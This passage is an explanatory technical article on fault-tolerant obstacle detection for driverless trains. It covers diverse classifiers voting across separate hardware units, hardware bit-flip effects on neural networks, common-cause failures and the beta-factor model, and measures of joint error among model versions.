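# Redundant diverse classifiers with majority voting across hardware units

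## What the architecture is and which failures it addresses

Redundant diverse classification with majority voting is a safety architecture for machines that must recognise something correctly before they act on it. A classifier is a trained model that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of labels. For a photograph of a railway line, the label might be "clear" or "blocked". In this architecture, several different classifiers run on several separate computers. Each computer reduces its classifiers' answers to one decision, and a final component acts on the computers' decisions. If one part fails, the working parts should outvote it.

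Driverless trains make a good running example because they need another way to notice obstacles. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) lists obstacle detection among the mandatory new functions that replace the driver's tasks. The closest published design is also for trains. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) analyses a detector for driverless freight trains that has three modules, each with two detection channels, and a voter over the three modules. *Using N-Version Architectures for Railway Segmentation with Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes a design with only one level of voting, in which three neural networks find the train's own track in the same camera image and a single step combines their outputs.

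### One image through nine classifiers

A forward camera on a freight train takes pictures continuously, and a copy of each picture goes to three processing units. A processing unit is a separate computer or chip that runs one or more classifiers and sends one decision to the voter. In this example, each unit runs three classifiers, and all nine are different. Each classifier is a version, one of several models built for the same task so that the system can compare their answers. N-version machine learning means running several different models, or one model on several different inputs, and combining the answers during operation.

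Suppose that a tree lies across the rails and the nine classifiers answer as follows.

| Unit | Answers of its three classifiers | Decision of the unit |
|---|---|---|
| A | blocked, blocked, clear | blocked |
| B | clear, blocked, clear | clear |
| C | blocked, blocked, blocked | blocked |

Each unit combines its classifiers' answers into one decision using a rule called the per-unit aggregation, here a simple majority. Two of unit B's three classifiers output "clear", so unit B wrongly decides "clear" despite the tree. The final voter, which combines the units' decisions into the system's output, receives two decisions for "blocked" and one for "clear", and the train brakes.

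This voter follows a k-out-of-n (koon) rule, which gives an output when at least k of n units agree on it; two out of three is written 2oo3. Gleirscher and colleagues note that authors use this shorthand in different senses. In their usage, a voter falls back to the safe side when too few results match. Their three modules are 3oo3, so one dissenting module is enough to hold the train. The choice of k trades missed obstacles against false alarms.

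Voting in two stages can give a different result from counting all nine answers at once, because the outcome also depends on how the wrong answers are distributed over the units. Two wrong classifiers in unit A and two in unit B produce a wrong output even if the other five are right. Five wrong answers still leave the output correct if three of them are in one unit and one is in each of the others.

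A classifier or a unit can also abstain, giving no label when confidence or agreement is too low. Three classifiers choosing between two labels always produce a majority, so abstention occurs only if the designer requires more than a majority, such as a minimum confidence score. If only unit A abstained on the tree, B would output "clear" and C "blocked", so no two units would agree and a 2oo3 voter would have no label to pass on. The system then needs a safe state, such as a controlled stop, that it can enter without harm when it has no trusted decision.

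### A broken computer and a badly trained model

The architecture must handle two kinds of fault. A random hardware fault is physical and occurs at an unpredictable time, such as a flipped memory bit. A systematic fault comes from the design, data or training, and recurs whenever the same conditions recur.

If a bit flip in unit B's memory makes it output "clear" for every picture, units A and C still answer correctly because they have their own memory and processors, and the voter passes on their decision. The units can run identical software and still handle this kind of fault, because a flipped bit in one computer gives no reason to expect the same flip in another. Aircraft engineers relied on this in SIFT, a flight-control computer that runs copies of a task on separate processors. According to *Design and Analysis of a Fault Tolerant Computer for Aircraft Control*, three copies tolerate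 any single failure in a processing unit or bus, and the machine can tolerate later failures after reconfiguring itself.

Now suppose that all three units work correctly and each runs a copy of the same model. The training data included few pictures of snow-covered trees on rails, and the model treats a white trunk as part of the background. Given a picture of such a tree, all three copies perform the same arithmetic and output "clear", so the voter detects no disagreement, and the same failure will happen again next winter. *N-version Machine Learning Models for Safety Critical Systems* (Machida, 2019) makes the general point that a model produces the same error from the same input, so running it redundantly cannot improve the reliability of the output.

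A trained model on sound hardware ordinarily returns the same label each time it receives the same picture. The randomness lies mostly in which pictures arrive, so when machine-learning papers, including Machida's, call a classifier's output stochastic, they can make a systematic fault sound random. A wrong label also gives no obvious sign of failure, unlike a computer crash. Neural-network classifiers give a best-effort result, as *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (2020) notes, and a picture unlike anything in the training data still gets a label.

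Copies of one model help somewhat if their inputs differ. Machida describes a vehicle with two cameras at different angles, where a model that misses an object in one picture may recognise it in the other. The Laboratory for System Dependability's *N-version Machine Learning System*, a web page from his group, reports a small test of this idea. The researchers took 980 images of handwritten zeros, added noise to them or rotated them slightly, and gave the variants to one neural network. Only one of the 980 produced an error common to the variants. However, handwritten zeros are a far easier test than trees at dusk, and bad weather can affect both cameras on a train at once.

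The more direct remedy for a systematic fault is to add a model that does not have it. Developers can vary the algorithm, the parameters, the training data, the programming language or the team. The Laboratory for System Dependability also gave the 980 zeros to three models of different kinds: a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), a support vector classifier (which draws a boundary between the classes) and a convolutional neural network. Only two zeros were misclassified by all three models, so the coverage of errors (the share of test inputs on which at least one version is right) was 978 out of 980, or 99.8 percent.

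That figure is an upper bound on the accuracy of a majority vote among three versions. The vote falls short of it when one version is right but the other two outvote it with the same wrong label. The lower bound is the certainty of accurate prediction, the share of test inputs on which every version is right.

How much voting helps depends on whether the versions' errors are independent, meaning that one version being wrong on an input does not change the chance that another is wrong on it. A common-cause failure, in which several units or versions fail from one shared cause, removes that independence. Mud on the example's single camera affects all nine classifiers at once. Shared training data can have the same effect less visibly. The three networks in *Using N-Version Architectures for Railway Segmentation with Deep Neural Networks* have different internal structures, but their training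 images came from one pool of 15,519, with 8,500 from a public railway dataset and 7,019 from videos of a single Norwegian line. If the pool lacks a certain kind of scene, none of the three networks is trained on it.

Gleirscher and colleagues go further in making the channels different. They recommend that one channel in each module use conventional image processing with no AI and the other use a neural network; two differently trained networks are their second choice. In either case, they require a statistical test of the channels' independence. Their analysis assumes that developers have already removed systematic faults from the ordinary hardware, software and firmware by working to SIL 4, the strictest of the railway industry's safety integrity levels. It therefore covers only transient and permanent hardware faults and the perception software's systematic failures to detect obstacles.

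The number of computers is therefore a poor measure of how much protection a layout gives. *A Fault-Tolerance Linguistic Structure for Distributed Applications* (De Florio, 2000) describes a more detailed notation by Algirdas Avižienis, in which nT/mH/pS stands for n executions, on m hardware channels, of p programs. The train in the example is 9T/3H/9S. A cheaper design, 9T/3H/3S, would install the same three classifiers on every unit. Both designs survive the loss of one computer. But in the cheaper one, two classifiers that miss snow-covered trees form a majority in all three units, and the final vote is three to nothing for "clear".

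### Why the two wrong answers differ in cost

An unsafe error is a wrong output that can lead to harm. The top-level hazard in Gleirscher and colleagues' analysis is an unsafe error in which the detector signals "no obstacle" when an obstacle is present. They set the tolerable rate at once per ten million hours of operation. They justify this target partly on the grounds that the train carries freight, so a collision would endanger fewer people than on a passenger train.

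The opposite mistake stops a train when the track ahead is empty. This wastes time and energy and may delay the trains behind, but it is far less serious than missing an obstacle, so designers bias the voting toward reporting one. Within each of the freight train's modules, the voter outputs "obstacle present" as soon as either channel does. If both channels detect an obstacle but estimate different distances, the voter takes the shorter one. If the channels keep disagreeing for long, it reports a perception fault to the train's control system.

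Letting any one channel stop the train increases false alarms, because each channel adds its own. In the extreme case, a detector that always output "blocked" would never make an unsafe error, but the train would never leave. A single accuracy figure doesn't show this tradeoff because it counts false alarms and unsafe errors equally.

All of this also assumes that stopping is harmless, which is usually true for a slow freight train. The signalling system controls which trains may enter a stretch of line, so a stationary train on a protected stretch endangers almost nobody. But a loaded train often needs many hundreds of metres to stop, and if a correct "blocked" result arrives when the train is already too close, braking only makes the collision less severe. Standing still can also be dangerous in some places, such as a tunnel with a fire in it or a level crossing with traffic waiting on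 both sides. There, a designer may prefer a degraded mode of operation to an immediate halt.

An aircraft in flight cannot make a controlled stop, so its control computer must keep producing correct commands after a fault. This is why a machine like SIFT needs enough working processors to mask the failed one. A train needs fewer units because it can brake when two of them disagree. It needs a third only if the operator wants the train to keep running after one unit has failed.

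### Where the idea comes from

The hardware half of the architecture goes back to lectures the mathematician John von Neumann gave at the California Institute of Technology. *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (von Neumann, 1952) proposed feeding the same information into several identical machines and accepting the result that most of them produced. He called the component that picks the result a "majority organ". Lyons and Vanderkulk renamed it a voting circuit in 1962, in an analysis of triple redundancy where the replicated module could be anything from a single logic gate to a complete computer. Von Neumann's original scheme already required errors to be independent. In the version that carries each signal on a bundle of wires, he added a box that shuffles the wires between stages, because his formula for the majority organ holds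 only if errors on its incoming wires are statistically independent.

Running the same program on identical machines does not protect against a mistake in that program. To address this, Avižienis and Liming Chen introduced N-version programming in 1977, defining it as "the independent generation of N ≥ 2 functionally equivalent programs from the same initial specification". The method assumes that separate teams will make mistakes independently, but according to the design-pattern paper *N-Version Programming*, John Knight and Nancy Leveson later found that this assumption does not hold.

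Lars Kai Hansen and Peter Salamon brought voting to neural networks in 1990 with *Neural Network Ensembles*, which used groups of similar networks to reduce the error that remains after training. In 2019, Machida proposed N-version machine learning as a counterpart to N-version programming. He noted that the analogy is limited because a model is built from examples rather than a specification, so its errors come mainly from the training data and the algorithm. His paper gives definitions and an illustrative calculation but leaves experiments for later. Its configurations combine the outputs of two or three modules at a single point. The two-level layout places a group of versions like his inside each of von Neumann's replicated machines, and adds a second vote across the machines.

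## What separate processing units protect against

If a hardware fault makes unit B report a clear track, units A and C can outvote it. This requires the train to carry three computers where one could do the work, and some cheaper protections fit inside a single computer or chip. Separate computers can also fail together, which limits how much protection voting provides. Hardware faults often have no effect on a neural network, which is relevant to both points.

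### From a flipped bit to a wrong label

Each layer of a neural network multiplies the numbers it receives (activations) by stored numbers (weights), adds the products, applies a simple function to each sum and passes the results on. The last layer produces one score per label, and the classifier outputs the label with the highest score. A high-energy particle can flip a bit in a weight, in an activation, or in a control register, which tracks where the chip is in the computation.

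*Single-Event Upset Analysis of a Systolic Array based Deep Neural Network Accelerator* (Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues, 2024) traced such flips through ten million simulations, with one flip in each, of a chip that multiplies 8-bit weights and activations and adds the products in 32-bit registers. Two ordinary steps of the computation erased the effects of many flips. The chip shortens each 32-bit sum to 8 bits by dropping its lowest digits, which removes any error in those digits. It then applies ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero, so an error in a sum that stays negative disappears too. Flips in the 32-bit registers seldom reached the output, but they caused the largest errors when they did.

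One flip per simulation is realistic. Jonckers and colleagues estimated 2.82 flips per ten million one-bit storage cells per day in geostationary orbit. Their largest design has 4,648 such cells, so it would have about one flip every two years in that orbit. Radiation on a railway is far weaker.

The damage also depends on which bit flips and how the chip stores numbers. In an 8-bit integer, flipping the lowest bit changes the value by 1 and flipping the highest changes it by 128. In a 32-bit floating-point number, flipping the top bit of the exponent turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. The same flip turns most numbers between 1 and 2 into a code for "not a number", which then spreads through later calculations. *Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection* (2025) identifies a change from 0 to 1 in this bit as the most destructive case. Its networks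 with ReLU, which has no upper limit, had an average error rate of 4.21 percent across the flipped bits. The rate was 2.55 percent with a sigmoid function, which limits every value to the range from 0 to 1. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) shows that an error can then shrink, accumulate or grow as it passes through further layers.

A flipped weight affects every picture until the computer reloads it, while a flipped activation affects only the current picture. However, a chip may write activations to memory after each block of layers and read them back, so *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (2021) models them as exposed to bit errors several times per picture, and the input picture only once.

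A hardware error is more likely to change the label when the scores are close. Suppose a classifier gives the fallen tree 3.4 for "blocked" and 2.1 for "clear". An error of 0.5 in either score would not change the label, but if dusk had brought the scores to 2.8 and 2.7, the same error could make the output "clear". Hardware faults are therefore most dangerous on difficult pictures, where other classifiers may already be wrong, leaving the vote with less margin.

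A bit flip in a control register can cause silent data corruption, a wrong result with no error signal. In *Safe-NEureka*, Tedeschi, Ghionda and colleagues (2026) injected 100,000 bit flips into the unprotected controller of a neural-network chip. Of the flips that had a visible effect, a minority made the chip hang and most produced wrong results. A corrupted counter, for example, can end a loop early, so the chip skips part of the computation and delivers the unfinished result as usual. A timer would catch a hang, but detecting silent data corruption requires some comparison.

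### Running the same computation twice

One way to check a calculation is to do it twice and compare the results. In tight lockstep, two processors execute the same instructions within about two clock cycles of each other, and a circuit compares everything they put on the system bus. Anti-lock brakes in cars use such processors. Doran and Veljanovska (2024) explain in *Hybrid Convolutional Neural Networks with Reliability Guarantee* that when the processors' outputs differ, the unit generally resets itself and leaves the braking to the driver.

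Powerful processors are harder to keep in step because their timing is less predictable. Arm's *comparing lock step redundant execution versus split lock technologies* describes an alternative in which two copies of an application run separately and a small, highly dependable core compares their outputs. Engineers also call this loose lockstep. The comparing core has to detect when both outputs are ready, which is difficult in practice.

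*Dependable Neural Networks Through Redundancy, A Comparison of Redundant Architectures* (Doran, Ielpo and colleagues, 2021) reports tests of an object-detection network on two Jetson TX1 boards, small Nvidia computers of the same model. Each board processed 500 images 100 times. Running times followed different patterns on the two boards, with unusually slow runs at different points, and the researchers could not explain the difference. A checker for such a pair must wait for the slower board and set a deadline after which it treats a missing answer as a fault. The train's final voter needs the same kind of deadline for its three units.

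Doran and colleagues saw more promise in a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits the designer can configure. Two copies of the network would run on one chip at the same clock rate and receive their data at the same moment. They had not finished building it when they published. This design makes the copies easier to compare, but they also share more, including the chip itself.

Neither kind of lockstep tests whether the model is right. For this reason, *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* leaves out an experiment with two identical networks, which was expected to show only random hardware errors. Comparing two copies also does not show which one is wrong. After a mismatch, the system can stop, repeat the calculation or consult a third copy.

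### Safe-NEureka: duplication inside one chip

Safe-NEureka is a design for a satellite's neural-network accelerator, a chip specialised in multiplying and adding. Its 16 processing elements form a four-by-four grid. In performance mode, the two halves of the grid compute different parts of a layer. In redundancy mode, both halves compute the same part, one of them a clock cycle later so that a brief disturbance does not strike both at the same step. The chip compares the results before writing them to memory and, if they differ, computes that part again.

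The rest of the chip has other protections. It has three copies of the controller, with a majority vote between them, because a fault there can affect every processing element. Error-correcting codes, extra bits stored with the data, let the chip repair one flipped bit in a 32-bit word and detect two.

Tedeschi and colleagues simulated the design at the level of individual logic gates. Each trial introduced one fault at a random time and place, either a flipped storage bit or a logic signal with the wrong value for one cycle. They ran 100,000 trials for each combination of chip and layer, using two small convolutional layers. In the original, unprotected chip, 6.50 to 7.60 percent of the faults put a wrong result into memory, while most of the others had no effect. Redundancy mode cut the failure rate to about 0.20 to 0.25 percent, a reduction of roughly 96 percent. The chip corrected every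 error it detected. The remaining wrong results came from faults in the voting circuits and the error-correction logic.

These percentages are shares of injected faults, not of pictures the chip would get wrong, because a wrong number in one layer may still lead to the right label. Each trial also contained only one fault, so the trials didn't cover a voltage dip that disturbs both halves. The chip sends the same weights to both halves, so a weight that is already wrong when it reaches them produces two matching wrong results. Only the error-correcting codes guard against this.

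The protection adds about 15 percent to the accelerator's area, far less than a second accelerator would. The main drawback is lower speed. On a typical layer, redundancy mode lowers throughput by 48 percent and energy efficiency by 53 percent compared with the original chip. A small image classifier takes 1.83 milliseconds in redundancy mode and 0.94 in performance mode. That delay would hardly matter on a train that processes a few dozen images per second, but a detector for distant obstacles would need a much larger network.

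Retrying a computation doesn't correct a permanent fault, because a broken multiplier gives the same wrong answer each time. Some accelerators therefore include spare processing elements. *Fault-Tolerant Deep Learning* (2022) compares designs that reserve each spare for one row or column with HyCA, a design whose spares can replace any element. Reserved spares run out when several faults occur close together, even if spares elsewhere are idle. HyCA can replace every broken element unless their number exceeds its spare capacity. But such designs find broken elements through periodic self-tests, which Tedeschi and colleagues consider too slow to catch a temporary bit flip.

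### Protecting only some layers

Another way to save computation is to duplicate only the part of the network on which safety depends. Doran and Veljanovska tried this on stop signs with a hybrid network that runs its first layer reliably and the rest normally. The reliable layer includes a filter that finds edges, and a separate check tests whether the edges form an octagon. The system accepts the label "stop sign" only if they do. It can use less critical labels, such as a parking ban, without the check.

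Inside the reliable layer, the program performs every multiplication twice. If the two products differ, it repeats the operation and raises an error counter, which falls with each correct operation. The program therefore does not report an isolated error, but it reports a failure after two errors in a row.

In a slow Python version, the first layer took 649 seconds with doubled multiplications and 302 seconds without them, so duplication slightly more than doubled the run time. Standard software needed 0.05 seconds. The researchers injected no faults, so they showed that the mechanism runs but did not measure how many errors it catches. They also cite earlier work which found that partial duplication cannot guarantee reliable execution of a whole network. Their own guarantee is narrower and relies on a feature that a simple program can check, such as the eight corners of a stop sign. Obstacles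 on a railway can have any shape, so they have no fixed outline to check.

Limiting the size of a network's intermediate values may be a better use of a small budget. *Robust Neural Networks* (Morais, 2021) compared several protections, including redundancy applied to the model, by injecting faults into convolutional networks while they classified images from four datasets. Only Ranger and a modified, compute-intensive form of training consistently improved fault tolerance. Ranger cuts off values outside their normal range, so it would stop a number like 10³⁸ from spreading. The result shows that extra copies of something inside a model need not make it more robust, but it doesn't count against voting among whole computers.

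### Different models on different hardware

The train's three units run different classifiers, which makes hardware faults harder to recognise. Different models disagree in normal operation, so a disagreement alone doesn't point to a broken unit. Faults are easier to recognise in the cheaper layout, where every unit runs the same three classifiers. Each classifier's output should exactly match that of its copies on the other units, so a mismatch means something has gone wrong in the hardware or its data.

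*Fault-Tolerant Ensemble CNNs Increasing Diversity Based on Knowledge Distillation* (Koeda, Tomioka and Saito, 2023) describes a system that runs four small networks, each on its own hardware module. The networks have the same first stage, with identical weights, but different later stages. Given the same picture, the four first stages should produce the same numbers. If one module's numbers differ, the system excludes that module and averages the answers of the other three.

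They compared this with three copies of a larger network under majority voting, using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes.

| Design | Accuracy, all modules working | Accuracy, one module faulty | Operations, all modules working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies of the large network | 92.58% | 92.58% | 100% |
| Four small networks, one shared first stage | 92.64% | 92.61% | 43% |
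| Four small networks in two pairs | 93.30% | 92.54% | 43% |

In the paired design, only the two members of a pair share a first stage. The pairs differ more from each other, which raises accuracy. But a mismatch within a pair does not show which member is faulty, so the system has to drop both. Sharing a first stage also lowers accuracy. In another comparison, four networks that shared nothing averaged 93.81 percent, against 92.60 percent for four with the same first stage.

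The check works best for permanent faults. A module uses the same circuits for all its layers, so a broken circuit should show up in the first stage. The check misses a single bit flip during the later stages. Koeda and colleagues ran their calculations on a desktop computer and obtained the accuracy after a fault by leaving networks out of the average. Their figures are therefore for a system that has correctly identified the faulty module. The design combines networks at only one level, with one network per module, so the results don't cover voting among several classifiers inside a unit.

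The NeuroComp project takes separation much further. In *Functional Stability of Software-Hardware Neural Network Implementation*, Senysh and Bychkov (2025) put each neuron of a small network on its own microcontroller, a simple computer that costs two to five dollars. They trained the network to predict a number from ten inputs in artificial data. During training they used dropout, which randomly switches off neurons so that the network does not depend on any one of them.

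Disconnecting three of the 20 hidden neurons raised the average squared error by 18 percent in the network trained with dropout and by 144 percent in a network trained without it. Senysh and Bychkov conclude that losing four to seven neurons causes an acceptable degradation of 10 to 30 percent, but in their measurements the error rises by 30 percent with four neurons disconnected and by 180 percent with seven.

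More importantly for a voting system, a disconnected microcontroller sends nothing, and the network treats its contribution as zero, which is the easiest kind of failure to tolerate. The experiments did not test a microcontroller with a flipped exponent bit, which would keep sending numbers, possibly enormous ones. Likewise, the train's voter can ignore a unit that stops sending results, but it can only outvote one that sends wrong results.

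### Two chips in a car

Tesla put duplicated hardware of this kind into mass-produced cars. It began shipping its Full Self-Driving computer in volume in March 2019, according to WikiChip. In slides for that year's Hot Chips conference, Bannon, Venkataramanan and colleagues at Tesla list two redundant main chips, redundant power supplies, and cameras with overlapping views and redundant paths. Malik (2019), in *details on teslas new big beefy chips*, reports that the cameras draw power from two separate supplies. Losing one supply should therefore leave the car with one working chip and some of its cameras.

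Both chips in Tesla's computer independently process the pictures from all the cameras, according to Wccftech's *Tesla’s In-House SoC Is Built On 14nm, Has A 260mm² Area*. They then exchange their final results, and one of the chips validates the data. CSIRO's *Homogeneous Redundancy*, a design guide from Australia's national science agency, describes the computer as an example of identical components that decide by consensus. This suggests that both chips run the same networks. If so, comparing their results would catch a hardware fault but miss an error in the model.

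Tesla also said that the car would keep driving if either chip failed. Consensus alone cannot provide that, because the remaining chip has no other output to compare with its own. The computer must first identify which chip has failed, which is easy if the chip stops responding and much harder if it keeps sending plausible but wrong answers.

It is less clear how much of the work the chips duplicate. CleanTechnica's *Tesla's New HW3 Self-Driving Computer* (2019) first described the second chip as providing redundancy and cross-checking without improving performance. A later version, preserved by The Mail Archive, adds a correction from Elon Musk that the second chip does improve performance. It can do so only if the chips divide at least some of the work, and neither chip checks work that the other does alone.

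Manufacturers' performance figures don't show whether a computer's chips do identical or different work. NVIDIA's *Tesla Raises the Bar for Self-Driving Carmakers* gives Tesla's computer 144 trillion operations per second, the sum over both chips, and adds up the chips in NVIDIA's own computer the same way. If both of Tesla's chips do identical work, the useful capacity is half that sum. Software can switch a computer between the two arrangements without any visible change in the hardware, so a safety assessment has to establish what each chip runs in the installed software version.

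### What separate units still have in common

Units that do identical work on separate boards still depend on many of the same things. The table lists the main ones for the train.

| Shared item | How one event can affect every unit | Possible separation |
|---|---|---|
| Power | A voltage dip corrupts memory or restarts all the computers | A supply for each unit |
| Clock | A faulty timing signal disturbs all the processors | An oscillator for each unit |
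| Temperature | A broken fan overheats the whole cabinet | Separate housings and cooling |
| Memory | Every unit reads the same damaged picture or weight file | Separate, error-corrected memory |
| Sensor feed | A frozen camera keeps sending an old picture of clear track | A second camera and cable |
| Compiler | A translation error puts the same wrong instruction into every program | Different compilers |
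| Numerical library | A faulty multiplication routine affects every model that calls it | Different libraries |
| Software update | A bad file reaches all the units overnight | Updating one unit at a time |

Low voltage is especially effective at causing errors in several places at once. *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators* (2020) uses a model in which the chance of a faulty memory cell rises exponentially as the voltage falls. A weak shared power supply could therefore cause many bit flips in all three units within the same second. The flips would still occur in different places, so the units might give different wrong answers, but the estimate of one upset every two years would no longer apply.

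Ageing is slower and easier to overlook. Voltage and heat slow a chip's transistors, and Koeda and colleagues cite an estimate that some circuits become about 10 percent slower in one year and 17 percent slower in ten. Three identical computers installed on the same day in the same warm cabinet may run short of timing margin at about the same time. Staggering their replacement or using chips from different manufacturers would help. But different chips may round numbers differently, in which case the system can no longer expect outputs to match exactly, even from identical models.

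### The beta-factor model

Engineers often estimate the effect of such shared causes with the beta-factor model. In this model, a fraction β of a unit's failures comes from shared causes and affects all the units together. The remaining fraction, 1 − β, affects one unit at a time, independently.

Let each unit have a probability Q of failing during some period, and let the voter need two matching decisions out of three. The probability that the vote fails is then approximately

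βQ + 3[(1 − β)Q]².

The first term accounts for failures with a shared cause. The second accounts for two independent failures in the same period, and it has a factor of 3 because three different pairs of units can fail.

If each unit's failure probability Q is 0.0001 and the shared-cause fraction β is 2 percent, shared causes contribute 0.02 × 0.0001 = 0.000002. The independent part of Q is 0.000098, so independent two-unit failures contribute 3 × 0.000098², or about 0.000000029. Shared causes therefore contribute about seventy times as much, although 98 percent of each unit's failures are independent.

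| β | Shared causes | Two independent failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.000000030 | 0.000000030 |
| 0.1% | 0.00000010 | 0.000000030 | 0.00000013 |
| 2% | 0.0000020 | 0.000000029 | 0.0000020 |
| 10% | 0.000010 | 0.000000024 | 0.000010 |

If the units shared no causes of failure, three would be more than 3,000 times as reliable as one. At a β of 2 percent, they are about 50 times as reliable. The two terms become equal only when β is near 0.03 percent, which would be hard to achieve for three computers in one vehicle and even harder to demonstrate.

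Under the same formula, using five units with a majority of three would reduce the independent term to about one in a hundred billion, but the shared term would stay at 0.000002, so spending money on two extra computers would bring almost no benefit. Halving β, for example by giving each unit its own power supply and cooling, would nearly halve the total.

All of this depends on β, which nobody can measure quickly because shared failures of good hardware are rare. Designers usually estimate it by judging how well they have separated the units. The model is also crude because it allows only two outcomes, one failed unit or all of them failed. If a fan that cools two of the three units breaks, both units could fail, which the model leaves out even though two failed units are enough to defeat the vote.

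Not every shared failure endangers the train. If all three units lose power, the voter receives no decisions and the train brakes. A faulty numerical library that makes every unit output "clear" is far more dangerous, because the vote is unanimous. In an unsafe-error calculation, Q should therefore count only failures that produce a wrong "clear", and β should be the shared fraction of those failures. That fraction may be higher than 2 percent even in a cabinet with excellent power supplies, because the units share software.

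## Making classifiers different and measuring how often they err together

The train's nine classifiers are different because separate power supplies and cooling don't help when all three units run classifiers that have learned the same mistake. A difference is useful only if it removes a cause of error the classifiers would otherwise share.

### What each kind of difference removes

The table lists seven ways to make classifiers differ. Each removes some shared causes of error and leaves others.

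| What differs | Shared cause it can remove | Shared causes that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | A kind of scene that one data set lacks | Scenes that every data set lacks |
| Labels | One annotator's mistakes or labelling rules | A poor definition of "obstacle" in the common specification |
| Learning algorithm | A weakness of one method | Gaps and mistakes in the data |
| Network architecture | A limit of one design, such as shrinking pictures until small objects vanish | Data, labels and training method |
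| Random initialisation | Accidents of a single training run | Data, labels, training method and architecture |
| Sensor | A condition that blinds one sensor, such as darkness for a camera | Conditions that affect every sensor, and shared labels |
| Altered copies of one input | Sensitivity to noise, position or brightness | Whatever the original picture lacks, and the model's own misconceptions |

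Training sets collected separately can still have the same gaps. If two teams film the same railway line in the same summer, neither will have pictures of snow. A developer who wants the second set to fill gaps in the first has to record when and where each picture was taken, then look for conditions that the first set lacks. Labels can also share flaws. Two teams may collect their own pictures but send them to the same annotation company, which instructs its staff to ignore anything lower than the top of the rail. Both models then learn to ignore a steel plate lying between the rails.

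Random initialisation is the easiest way to make classifiers differ. A network starts with random weights, which training then adjusts. Different starting weights lead to different final weights, which tends to change the network's answers for pictures near the boundary between two labels. Changing the starting weights does not make up for missing training data, such as pictures of snow.

Giving each classifier a different sensor changes the information it receives. Lidar measures distances with laser pulses, so it can detect a tree at night when a camera records only darkness. But heavy snowfall can impair both sensors. If engineers label the lidar data using the camera images, the labels will also miss objects that were too dark for the camera.

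Altered copies of one picture, such as brighter or mirrored ones, add no information, but they can reveal that an answer depends on an irrelevant detail. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a similar test on language models answering multiple-choice questions. Shuffling the answer options changed some of the answers, so the models' earlier answers had been consistent partly because the options stayed in the same positions. However, on several difficult science questions, every participant who ran them got the same wrong answer in all repeated samples. A minority of the questions appeared to be ambiguous or mislabelled.

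### Five measures on ten pictures

Suppose three versions, A, B and C, label ten test pictures.

| Pictures | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 (daylight) | right | right | right |
| 8 (low sun) | right | right | wrong |
| 9 (dusk) | wrong | wrong | right |
| 10 (snow-covered tree) | wrong | wrong | wrong |

Each version is right on eight pictures. A majority vote is also right on eight, because A and B outvote C at dusk, so voting gains nothing here. The measures below help explain why. In the formulas, S is the set of test pictures, E with a version's letter is the set of pictures that version gets wrong, and vertical bars around a set mean the number of pictures in it.

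Coverage of errors = 1 − |E_A ∩ E_B ∩ E_C| / |S| = 1 − 1/10 = 0.9

Certainty of accurate prediction = 1 − |E_A ∪ E_B ∪ E_C| / |S| = 1 − 3/10 = 0.7

Coverage subtracts only the pictures that every version gets wrong, and certainty subtracts those that at least one version gets wrong. Both describe the whole group, so they do not show which versions resemble each other. The overlap of two error sets does:

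α = |E_A ∩ E_B| / min(|E_A|, |E_B|)

Machida calls this the intersection of errors. For A and B it is 2/2 = 1, and for A and C it is 1/2 = 0.5. Multiplying this value, α, by the error rate of the more accurate version gives the share of pictures that both get wrong. For A and C, that is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

Machida has a separate measure for one model that receives two different inputs, x₁ and x₂, showing the same scene:

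β = Pr[x₂ ∈ E | x₁ ∈ E]

β is the probability that the model is wrong on the second input if it is wrong on the first, so a low β means high input diversity. It is unrelated to the beta factor for hardware failures. Suppose version A got two scenes wrong with the first camera and gets one of them wrong again with a second camera. Then β is 0.5. If the two inputs caused errors independently, β would equal the model's ordinary error rate of 0.2.

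The fifth measure is the Pearson correlation of the error indicators, which are 1 when a version is wrong and 0 when it is right. If two versions have error rates p₁ and p₂, it is

ρ = (Pr[both wrong] − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

For A and C, ρ is (0.1 − 0.04) / 0.16, or 0.375. It is 1 for A and B, and 0 for independent errors.

Overlap and correlation can differ widely for the same pair of versions. Suppose one version is wrong on 20 percent of pictures and another is wrong on half of those and no others. The overlap is 1, because the better version is wrong only where the other is too, but the correlation is only 0.67. Overlap also doesn't correct for chance. Two poor versions that are each wrong on 80 percent of pictures must have an overlap of at least 0.75. Correlation corrects for the error rates, so it doesn't show how often the versions are wrong.

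None of the five measures records whether two wrong versions give the same wrong label. Two wrong versions always agree if the only labels are "clear" and "blocked", but with more labels they may disagree, which at least lets a voter detect an error.

### Easy pictures and hard pictures

All of these numbers depend on the test pictures. Suppose a developer has 900 pictures taken in good light and 100 taken in snow at dusk. In good light, two versions are each wrong on nine pictures, but never on the same one, so they disagree on 18 and coverage is perfect. In the snow, each is wrong on 30 pictures, including 25 that both get wrong.

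A test confined to good light would suggest that the versions complement each other very well. A developer who then assumed that errors in snow were independent would estimate 9 joint errors per 100 pictures instead of 25. Errors on easy pictures often come from a peculiarity of one model, such as its response to an odd shadow, while errors on hard pictures more often come from something that affects every model, such as poor contrast or missing training examples. The theory of shared difficulty, which is part of the failure calculation, treats this effect mathematically.

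Overall coverage in this example is 97.5 percent, but in snow it is 75 percent. A railway with long winters will have many more pictures of snow than the test set does, so the developer needs to measure joint errors separately for each condition in which the train will run.

### An experiment on driving perception

*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) estimates that showing directly that an automated car's perception is safe enough would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled video frames. Redundancy could reduce this number. Two independent subsystems that each fail once in a million cases fail together once in a trillion, and a failure rate of one in a million is much easier to test. In the paper's most favourable scenario, using two independent subsystems reduced the requirement to 52 million frames.

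The shortcut is very sensitive to correlation. If each subsystem has a small failure probability p, the probability that both fail is approximately

ρp + p².

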